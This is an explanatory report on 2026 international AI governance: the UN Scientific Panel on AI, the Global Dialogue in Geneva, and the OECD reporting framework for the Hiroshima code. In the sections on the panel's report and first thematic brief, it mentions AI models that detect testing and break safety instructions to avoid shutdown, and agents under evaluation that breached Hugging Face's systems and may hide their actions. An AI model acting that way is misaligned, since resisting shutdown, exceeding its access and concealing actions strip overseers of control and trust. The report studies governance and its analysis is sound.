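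Members serve in a personal capacity from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. They have the UN legal status of "experts on mission", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it has no rule on when a member with a conflict should stay out of a discussion. This matters because, by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

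The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, under Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and ITU and UNESCO also provide staff. Oweke writes that governments had not wanted to give the secretariat to Gill's office, because UN agencies compete for mandates and donors, and had preferred to draw on a group of agencies. The panel's first report credits three people from the United Nations University with helping to draft and edit it, and lists nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN. The three editors answer to the panel on content. The panel maintains that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that its findings need no UN approval.

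Funding is a weaker point. The resolution requires the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and allows anyone else to contribute voluntarily if the contribution is public. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, where Guterres presented his list, a journalist pointed out that the UN was warning it could run out of money in July. Guterres replied that he was sure of finding funds for a purpose of global interest. Asked whether the United States would pay its dues, he said only that "obligations are obligations".

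The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, have given money or in-kind support. The secretariat says the panel could not have done its work without them. In June Bengio asked the General Assembly to keep paying for in-person meetings. The United States cannot outvote the panel's supporters, but it can hurt the panel by withholding money from the UN. The voluntary donors offer some protection, but they have no obligation to continue.

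The panel's mandate is also less secure than the term "standing body" implies. The General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact in 2027, before the first members finish their term, and may decide then whether to continue the panel's terms of reference.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a recorded vote, but the United States requested one on the appointment of the 40 members. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, argued that the panel went far beyond the UN's authority and expertise, AP (2026) reported. She said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and she objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members. She also urged the UN to keep to its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according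 to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

The result was 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay, with two abstentions. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did China and Russia. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so about 61% of the membership voted in favour.

The American claim that the UN was trying to regulate AI does not fit the resolution, under which the panel summarises research and may not prescribe policy. The complaint about how members were selected is better supported, since civil society groups had also regretted the loss of the independent appointment committee, and the bodies that reviewed the candidates all belong to the UN. Formally, the United States objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which might suggest that it would have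 accepted a different list or selection method. But it also called the Global Dialogue an overreach, and that body has no appointed experts, so better selection alone would probably not have won American support.

Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, an expert on AI regulation whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Because the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject him without withholding its vote from the other 39. Mexico, which supported the panel, said it regretted that anyone had requested a vote on the entire list.

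At the meeting, the British representative urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. China asked the panel to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development and to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves, as a "core issue". Iran made a similar request. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, also regretted the vote.

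Each state has one vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto, so the United States could not block the appointments without a majority on its side. If the resolution had required consensus, a single objection could have left the panel without members.

The Scientific Panel's membership terms also protected it. It has no national seats, unlike the advisory panel for Bengio's other report, which lost its American seat. Its two American members are Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. They serve as individuals until 2029, and the US government cannot recall them.

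The United States was not boycotting UN expert bodies in general. At the same meeting, the General Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the UN's Joint Inspection Unit without a vote.

### The preliminary report

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. They had less than four months to prepare a report for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. In that time they held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in Madrid. Bengio described the process to the General Assembly on 19 June, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members chose seven themes and ranked the working groups they wanted to join. Any member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one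 volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions.

The result, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), came out on 1 July. Its seven domains are:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
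- management, governance and reliability

The panel called the report preliminary because it had so little time. According to its *Preliminary Report* page, the panel's first full annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. The preliminary report's main warning, as summarised on that page, is that safeguards are failing to keep pace with capabilities.

Much of the evidence for that warning concerns testing. The companies that build advanced models also design most of the methods for judging their safety, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share, so the panel concluded that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The panel repeated the International AI Safety Report's warning that models can recognise when they are being tested, and added that some have broken safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid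 being shut down. Many older tests are now too easy to distinguish between very capable models. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

The panel also found that a few companies in a few countries control AI development. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China had 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of all these models. These figures help to explain the American objection, since the United States has the most to lose from international scrutiny of AI and much of the information is there. The objection had limited effect because the US government has only one vote in the General Assembly.

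The benefits of AI were clearest where institutions were ready to use it. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and it prevented blindness because an existing care network could treat the patients it identified. The evidence on jobs conflicted. Employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, whereas Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel took this as evidence that the same technology has different effects in different institutional settings, although the comparison is loose because the American figure covers only young workers.

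The report discusses inequality more than one would expect in an ordinary safety review. AI development reflects only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages in use. Citing UN trade officials, the panel noted that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Few of these countries had their own experts who could assess advanced models, so the panel provides them with something new rather than replacing anything the United States used to give them.

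The American and British governments and the International AI Safety Report had all reduced their focus on discrimination. The panel comes closer to filling that gap. It reported growing evidence that poorly designed or poorly tested AI systems contribute to unjust outcomes.

The panel made no policy recommendations, because its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. But readers could easily take some of its statements as advice. It wrote, for example, that building national and regional AI safety institutes "may help" countries develop capacity, and that a proposed Global Fund on AI might help pay for computing power and skills. This wording leaves the decision to governments, as the resolution requires, but the panel still used judgement in choosing which options to mention.

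A second limit, which affects safety more directly, is that the resolution confines the panel to the non-military domain. This excludes autonomous weapons and the military side of malicious chemical and biological use. The boundary is not clear, since the report warns that AI could help inexperienced private actors misuse biotechnology. Governments that want a detailed assessment of biological risk still have to rely mainly on other sources, such as the safety institutes and Bengio's other report.

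The panel expects its scientific character to make its findings "resilient to political cycles". The text itself has been so far, because no government had the power to change it, but governments that dislike the findings may not read them.

### Thematic briefs

The resolution allows the panel to publish thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary, so it can respond to events between annual reports. The first brief, released on 21 September 2026, examined whether people can keep control of AI agents. It drew on wider research and on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

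The panel used "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Researchers had long named three conditions for it: a goal that differs from what people intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) that all three had now come together in a real system outside the laboratory. Someone stopped the incident, but the panel concluded that this gave no assurance that people could reliably control more capable agents, which would be harder to monitor and better at hiding what they were doing.

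The brief gives two explanations of what went wrong, which require different remedies. The more immediate one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity while safeguards fell behind capabilities. Better practice could largely fix this. The panel was more worried by the second, that current training methods may lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal their actions. If so, safeguards may stop working once agents can understand them and plan around them.

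One incident can show that the three conditions can occur together, but not how often they will. The panel was careful neither to predict a severe loss of control nor to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable. It has no power to investigate a company, because its mandate is to analyse existing research. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one as an advance, unedited version while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The timing was good if the aim was to get their attention, but it meant less checking.

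The brief cited aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as sectors that learned to manage serious risks through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. It also suggested that a failure could spread across borders and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The United States had objected in February, telling the UN to concentrate on core missions, including international peace and security. If governments come to see uncontrolled AI agents as a security problem, it will be harder to argue that the subject lies outside the UN's competence.

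A later brief, UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, appeared in November. It reports the panel's findings that countries can benefit from AI without developing the most advanced models themselves, and that applications for specific tasks have already produced documented benefits in health and agriculture. Access alone is not enough, because many systems perform much worse in under-represented languages, and in some of these languages users can get around safety protections more easily. Tests developed with native speakers would let a country find these weaknesses itself.

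The brief is poor evidence of Chinese influence. China had asked for a focus on capacity-building in February, but so had many developing countries, and the July report had already discussed it at length. Neither of the two subjects the panel chose was on its July list of possible topics, which included the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures. But the list was explicitly open-ended, and the summer incident was a good reason to depart from it.

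### The dispute over independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had asked for trust without showing how it had earned it. They were not hostile to the project, and Dignum had sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel. They said they had no evidence that companies or governments had captured the panel, but that outsiders had no way to check.

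As part of this complaint, Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they can with the summaries of the UN's climate panel, or whether the panel set its own agenda. The rules resolve much of this uncertainty. Neither governments nor the UN approve the text, and the panel chooses the subjects of its briefs. General Assembly members heard about the report's structure and process in June, before publication, but had no right to edit it.

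The criticism about money and private interests is stronger. The panel named its donors but did not give amounts or conditions, or separate cash from help in kind. It also published no declarations of interests by individual members. It could follow the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of individual disclosures, or the World Health Organization, which publishes experts' interests before meetings. Tucker and colleagues also wanted a standing committee on conflicts of interest, rules for when members must withdraw from a discussion, and pooled funding so that no donor could be linked to a particular report. The panel's main answer is personal promises of independence, which do not meet these requests.

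Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel criticised companies for judging their own models while relying on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This is only partly fair, because some of the evidence comes from organisations that are not developers. The chart of benchmark scores uses data from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the panel cites work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, on how long a task AI agents can complete. But outside evaluators depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and the panel could have explained how it allowed for that.

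The third dispute was over priorities. Tucker and colleagues thought that the report put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matched the research interests of some prominent members. The report's contents do not support this very well. Two of its eight main findings deal mainly with the testing or autonomy of advanced systems, while most of the others concern concentrated power, unequal access, information and human rights. The impression may come from the publicity. The official summary's central warning was about inadequate safeguards, and Bengio said in the press release, as Xinhua reported, that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The first thematic brief has since added to that emphasis.

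Another objection was that the panel focused too much on governance failures and neglected rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on algorithms. Tucker and colleagues feared that this would encourage governments to act at their own discretion. They pointed to a US Commerce Department directive of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. The directive came before the panel's report, so it is an example of the danger but not evidence that the panel contributed to it.

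Remarks by Ressa, one of the co-chairs, support their demand for more visible disagreement. The panel's task is to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, but its report presents a "broad consensus" and adds only that no member need endorse every point. Ressa admitted to the General Assembly that consensus among 40 people pulls a text toward the centre, and described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her account is honest, but governments still cannot see which stronger findings the members discussed or how many supported them. A note recording minority views, like the one the original rules of the International AI Safety Report allowed, would help.

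Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticised the panel's definition of AI, which describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". He compared it with earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, and the EU's AI Act later kept the idea that people design systems to operate with some autonomy. The panel's definition mentions neither objectives nor design. Salvaggio argued that this hides the people responsible for AI, and he linked the wording to Bengio's concern with systems that act in ways their designers do not expect.

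The textual comparison is accurate, but the conclusion goes too far. As Salvaggio acknowledged, the same report identifies decisions about design and deployment as the primary drivers of harm. It also states that private companies make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. There is no direct evidence that Bengio's views produced the definition, which 40 people had to accept. The criticism matters more for the future, because if legislators copy the definition without the passages about companies, a law could describe what a system does and leave out who is answerable for it. In its 2027 report, the panel could prevent this by adding a clause about the people who design and deploy AI.

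Oweke had argued in June that a scientific body needs both credibility, which requires freedom from governments, and political legitimacy, which requires governments to feel that it responds to their priorities. In his view, too much government involvement damages the science, while complete isolation makes the body irrelevant to policy. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels balance the two through assemblies of governments that set rules and approve summaries, though this makes their cycles last several years. The Scientific Panel reports every year and has no such assembly. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for it, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not explain how the panel should make its rules of procedure.

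Ressa answered Oweke by name in the General Assembly. She said he had identified the central question, whether science could stay independent of politics and of the industry that builds AI, and that the members felt pressure from both but had "held the line". She also reported that agreement across national divides had been remarkably easy on most issues, which is encouraging for a panel with members from China, Russia, Ukraine's allies and the United States. But her answer relies on the conduct of the present members, so it is no assurance that the panel would stay independent if later members were less careful or a government applied more pressure than any has so far.

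Tucker and colleagues worry that states may have too much influence over the panel, while Oweke worries that states may be too disconnected from it. Publishing the panel's procedures would partly address both concerns, because scientists could see that governments cannot alter findings and governments could see how to submit evidence or questions. Britain asked for such procedures on the day of the appointments. In June, Bengio said that the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts, and the panel promised wider consultation in its report. In July, however, Tucker and colleagues still found no clear account of how members settle disagreements.

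## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel in the same resolution. The panel may present evidence but may not tell governments how to respond, so governments discuss that in the Dialogue. All UN member states can attend, as can companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The United States sent a speaker, although it had stayed away from the launch in September 2025.

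### What the Dialogue may do

The Dialogue's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, describes a platform "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to hold open discussions on governing AI. Its stated aim is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides, so safety is one subject among several. Like the panel, the Dialogue excludes military uses of AI because governments prefer to discuss them in separate security forums, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

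After each session the two co-chairs, both ambassadors to the UN, write a summary of what they heard. Governments don't sign it, and it doesn't bind them or any company. The 2027 co-chairs have the harder task of finding "common understandings" among governments, but these would be political statements too. India's minister called the Dialogue "a deciding forum" at the Geneva meeting, but its mandate does not support that description.

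The Dialogue's lack of power gives it some protection, because governments that dislike it have no rules to block. But CSIS concluded in 2025 that the US rejection of the Dialogue substantially reduced its near-term relevance, because it is hard to govern a technology without the country that leads in it.

### The consultations

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue. Both run small diplomatic missions, and Tammsaar said some of the staff had worked on the event for 249 days. ITU and UNESCO coordinated the secretariat. The co-chairs invited governments and other participants to help lead the thematic discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

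López told journalists that the process should produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, published in January 2026 by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, went further. It proposed that the Dialogue aim for a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" to move from fragmented efforts to execution.

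Six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

Many countries cannot test or audit an advanced AI system, so for them capacity-building includes acquiring the means to check whether a system is safe. The ranking therefore does not mean that governments chose development over safety. It still affects what a universal forum is likely to spend its time on, because a government without computing power or trained staff has more pressing needs than an agreement on how American and Chinese companies should test their next models.

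It is also hard to tell how the submissions influenced the agenda. The day after the session closed, technology companies, academics and civil society groups met in Geneva to discuss it. Their recurring requests included greater transparency about the agenda and its inputs, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

### Two days in Geneva

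Attendance counts differ. In his closing speech, Tammsaar cited more than 4,200 registered participants from nearly 170 member states, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs' summary puts attendance at more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, with over 60 ministers. The larger number probably includes people who registered but did not attend. By the co-chairs' count, at least 30 of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation, so the common description of the meeting as one where all 193 sat at the same table is slightly wrong.

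The discussions covered four themes:

- the opportunities of AI and its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- the divides between countries in access to AI and the ability to use it
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights, including human oversight of AI systems

At the opening, Guterres described AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, which would require companies to prove that systems accessible to children are safe, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance*. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue does not cover them.

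Germany made the most concrete announcement on safety. Its digital minister said the country would establish a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems and advise the government. Bahrain said it was leading exploratory work towards a study of a global AI treaty. Singapore described its work with international standards bodies on methods for testing generative AI, and Chile suggested a network of "sandboxes", where developers could try out AI systems under common rules.

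Other governments were more concerned about access. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". Russia's deputy minister complained that the companies that control models, cloud services and chips sometimes restrict who can use them, and offered Russian technology as an alternative.

Tammsaar concluded that the world had principles for AI but lacked "practical mechanisms" for applying them. He described the safety discussions as covering a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards, but nobody in Geneva had the authority to adopt either.

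### How the United States took part

Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States on the second afternoon. Tanner and colleagues describe this as working-level participation. Most of the speakers around her were ministers.

Strickland said that people would gain the benefits of AI only through widespread adoption, which governments could encourage by using AI themselves and helping to build trust in it. She called voluntary cooperation between government and industry "the only AI security approach agile enough" to meet new challenges without stifling innovation. Her main international proposal was to spread American AI technology to partner countries, which she hoped would create opportunities for "bilateral diplomacy". In the UN transcript, which breaks off in her final sentence, she neither endorses nor criticises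 the Dialogue and does not mention the Scientific Panel.

This was a change in conduct from September 2025, when the United States skipped the Dialogue's launch a day after Kratsios spoke to the Security Council. American policy had changed much less. SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI".

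The choice of speaker suggests that Washington gave the Dialogue a low priority. An adviser from Kratsios's office spoke in Geneva. Kratsios had led the delegation to New Delhi himself, with two under secretaries and an ambassador, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had given some sign of flexibility five weeks earlier. He called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He said the administration had not decided how to proceed, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

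In September, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). This implies that the United States can accept talks as long as they produce no rules. Its presence in Geneva is consistent with that position, so it is weak evidence of renewed support for the process.

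### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", none of which includes a commitment. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* contains the wording of all four. The last column of the table gives examples of what a commitment might have contained.

| Area | What the co-chairs observed | What a commitment might have added |
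|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity | A process for assessing risks before deployment |
| Divides between countries | Investment, cooperation and access to technology are essential | An amount of money, a donor and a date |
| Human rights and children | Protection must be considered throughout the life of an AI system | Duties for developers, such as Guterres's proposed pledge |
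| International cooperation | No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet | Named standards that governments would align |

The strongest wording is in the third area, which says human rights "must be considered", but a government or company could consider them without changing what it does.

Three of the four areas correspond to themes of the Geneva meeting. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which most groups other than governments had ranked first, is the only theme without its own area. The list mentions risk only as something to weigh against opportunity, and harm mainly in connection with children. The co-chairs found no comparable convergence on how to test advanced models, when to report incidents or how to keep AI agents under human control.

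Countries may agree less than they appear to, even on human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, compared written statements from the session. It found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly relied on international human rights law. The article concluded that countries are divided over the need for an approach based on human rights.

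That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because leaving human rights out of a short statement doesn't mean opposing them. Uruguay itself belongs to the Group of 77, as do Indonesia and India, which both endorsed human rights in their speeches. A bloc's joint statement may leave out what its members would say individually. The comparison does show that human rights are not yet a common starting point for negotiations. The scholars thought access to technology was a more promising subject, since it recurred across the statements and could lead to commitments.

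Child protection is the safety issue with the best prospects for agreement. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that it stood out among the themes in the summary. G7 leaders had agreed on measures for minors in June, and Strickland included child protection in her description of American policy. An agreement on child protection would be useful but would do little about loss of control or biological misuse.

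### A mandate for one more session

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. On 16 October the president of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The page describes the Dialogue as an annual event, but governments have so far authorised only the 2026 and 2027 sessions. The Scientific Panel's members, by contrast, serve until 2029.

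A third session would therefore need a new decision by the General Assembly, most obviously at the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues expect the review to coincide with the New York session, although the UN's page lists only an annual forum on science and technology alongside the session.

The United States cannot veto a renewal, which would pass easily if governments voted as they did on the panel's members. The greater risk is that the Dialogue's supporters accept a weaker mandate to avoid a vote, because both the Compact and the 2025 resolution passed by consensus. Supporters would also have to find money and two more governments willing to spend months on the preparations.

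The new co-chairs have to find common understandings shortly before governments judge whether the Dialogue is worth keeping. This gives them an awkward incentive to pursue a modest text on children and capacity-building, which would be easier to present as a success than a failed attempt to agree on frontier AI.

The UN will also have a new leader by then. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and in late November governments had not yet chosen his successor. The Secretary-General does not decide whether the Dialogue continues, but oversees the UN technology office that supports it, proposes the members of the Scientific Panel and can keep raising the subject with governments, as Guterres has often done.

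The United States has more influence over this appointment than over the Dialogue. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Washington could block a candidate who wanted a larger UN role in AI, though nobody has reported it doing so. Governments are unlikely to lose interest in AI when Guterres leaves. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in September mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier.

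### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight. This request went well beyond what the Dialogue can do. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

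Guterres said countries could keep their own approaches while using comparable evaluations, common terminology and lessons from serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted more openness about near misses so that countries could learn from one another. These are modest technical steps compared with a treaty. Independent oversight would be harder because overseers would need access to companies' models and the authority to use it.

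The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that governments should use the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Dialogue's only meeting before his deadline is the May session, which opens more than four months after he leaves office.

The response in Bridgetown was sympathetic but focused on other needs. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Although the summit was devoted to safety, its main request, in a closing call to action described by Xinhua, was for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South.

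China supported the idea in general terms but did not take up the deadline. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council on 24 November that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology and that countries should work towards a framework with broad consensus, according to Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026). He wanted AI to remain under human control, but also objected to technological barriers and overly broad appeals to national security, objections China often makes to American export controls.

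Other major powers had set out their positions at a Security Council meeting on 23 September, described in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). France urged governments to write rules together within the UN and establish a global mechanism for governing AI. Kratsios said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, and said any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Those terms would give individual governments more power to block an agreement, and would give a smaller role to the companies and civil society groups that take part in the Dialogue.

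A global framework by November 2027 therefore looks unlikely. Agreement on terminology or incident reports is more plausible, particularly since the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in September, outside the UN process. In an earlier discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants thought substantive UN outcomes would depend on such US-Chinese cooperation.

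### Legitimacy and the lowest common denominator

The main argument for the Dialogue is that AI affects every country, while only a few have a say in how companies develop it. Smaller groups such as the G7 cannot claim to speak for the rest. The minister from the Maldives, a country of about half a million people, told the meeting that his country was not there "to be a footnote". Several participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for global South governments to shape AI governance.

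One objection to the Dialogue is that a forum open to everyone can agree only on what everyone already accepts. CSIS called the resolution that created it a "minimum common denominator" outcome, and the co-chairs' four areas of convergence fit that description. The Center on International Cooperation, which supports the process, acknowledges that the Dialogue's openness is both the source of its legitimacy and its greatest difficulty.

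Governments did not go to Geneva to negotiate a text, however, so the meeting was not a fair test of the objection. Universal membership is also not the only reason for weak results. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunity in June, and 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization proposed by China. Both groups found agreement easier partly because each left out the rival power. But the American-led statement favoured growth, and participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion thought the Chinese initiative offered no clear commitments.

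Legitimacy also matters more for some tasks than for others. Broad membership helps with a common definition of a serious AI incident, which becomes more useful as more countries use it. A requirement to test frontier models before release depends mainly on the few countries where developers are based. Support from 160 other governments could put pressure on those countries, but the requirement would still need their consent.

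If the 2027 co-chairs seek consensus, a US delegation could therefore weaken the common understandings. Without one, the other countries would be freer to agree among themselves, but their agreement would leave out most of the leading developers.

Governments could get around the problem by bringing their own commitments, which do not need everyone's approval. Tammsaar relayed a challenge to arrive in 2027 with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments". Germany's planned institute is an example of what such a commitment could look like. If other governments announced similar plans with budgets and dates, the second Dialogue could record concrete promises on safety even if the common text remained weak.

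## The OECD reporting framework for the Hiroshima code

The G7 and the OECD have run the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code since February 2025. It is a practical mechanism of the kind that Tammsaar found lacking in Geneva. Companies supply its content through their own answers, so a change of government in Washington affects it only indirectly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each filed twice since Trump returned to office.

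### From the code to the questionnaire

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in May 2023, and in December its digital ministers adopted a package of texts, which the leaders then endorsed. As Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, the package included principles for everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI, and the Hiroshima code, which gives developers more detailed guidance. Developers that follow the code undertake to:

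1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development and deployment
2. find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release
3. publish the capabilities, limits and suitable uses of their systems
4. share information and report incidents
5. adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders
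7. help users to recognise AI-generated content, where feasible
8. give priority to research on safety and social risks
9. give priority to systems that address major global problems
10. support international technical standards
11. control the data they use and protect personal data and intellectual property

At first, nobody was responsible for checking whether developers followed the code. G7 ministers promised a monitoring mechanism in the Trento Declaration of March 2024, and their working group asked the OECD to design one. G7 leaders repeated the commitment in their Apulia communiqué that summer. According to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), the OECD tested a draft questionnaire from 9 July to 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations in 10 countries, including global technology companies, start-ups, research institutes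 and firms that audit AI systems. G7 governments received the results on 18 September. The OECD then compared the draft with other reporting schemes to avoid duplication, and built an online form.

The framework opened on 7 February 2025, just before the main meetings of the Paris summit and 18 days after Trump took office. Most of its design therefore dates from the Biden years, when the American government still supported this kind of work, while its operation falls in the period of retreat.

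### How an organisation reports

Organisations may report if they are based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (a related group of governments), or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. They can report at any time. The first version of the framework had 39 questions in seven sections, and the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* links each section to actions in the code.

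| Section | Questions | Actions in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Organisational governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
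| Human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

The questions cover every action in the code at least once, but they are more general than the code. None of the 39 questions mentions biological threats or self-replicating models, although the code names both. The first question is instead about how each organisation defines and classifies risks. A developer could complete the form without disclosing whether it tests its models' ability to help with biological weapons.

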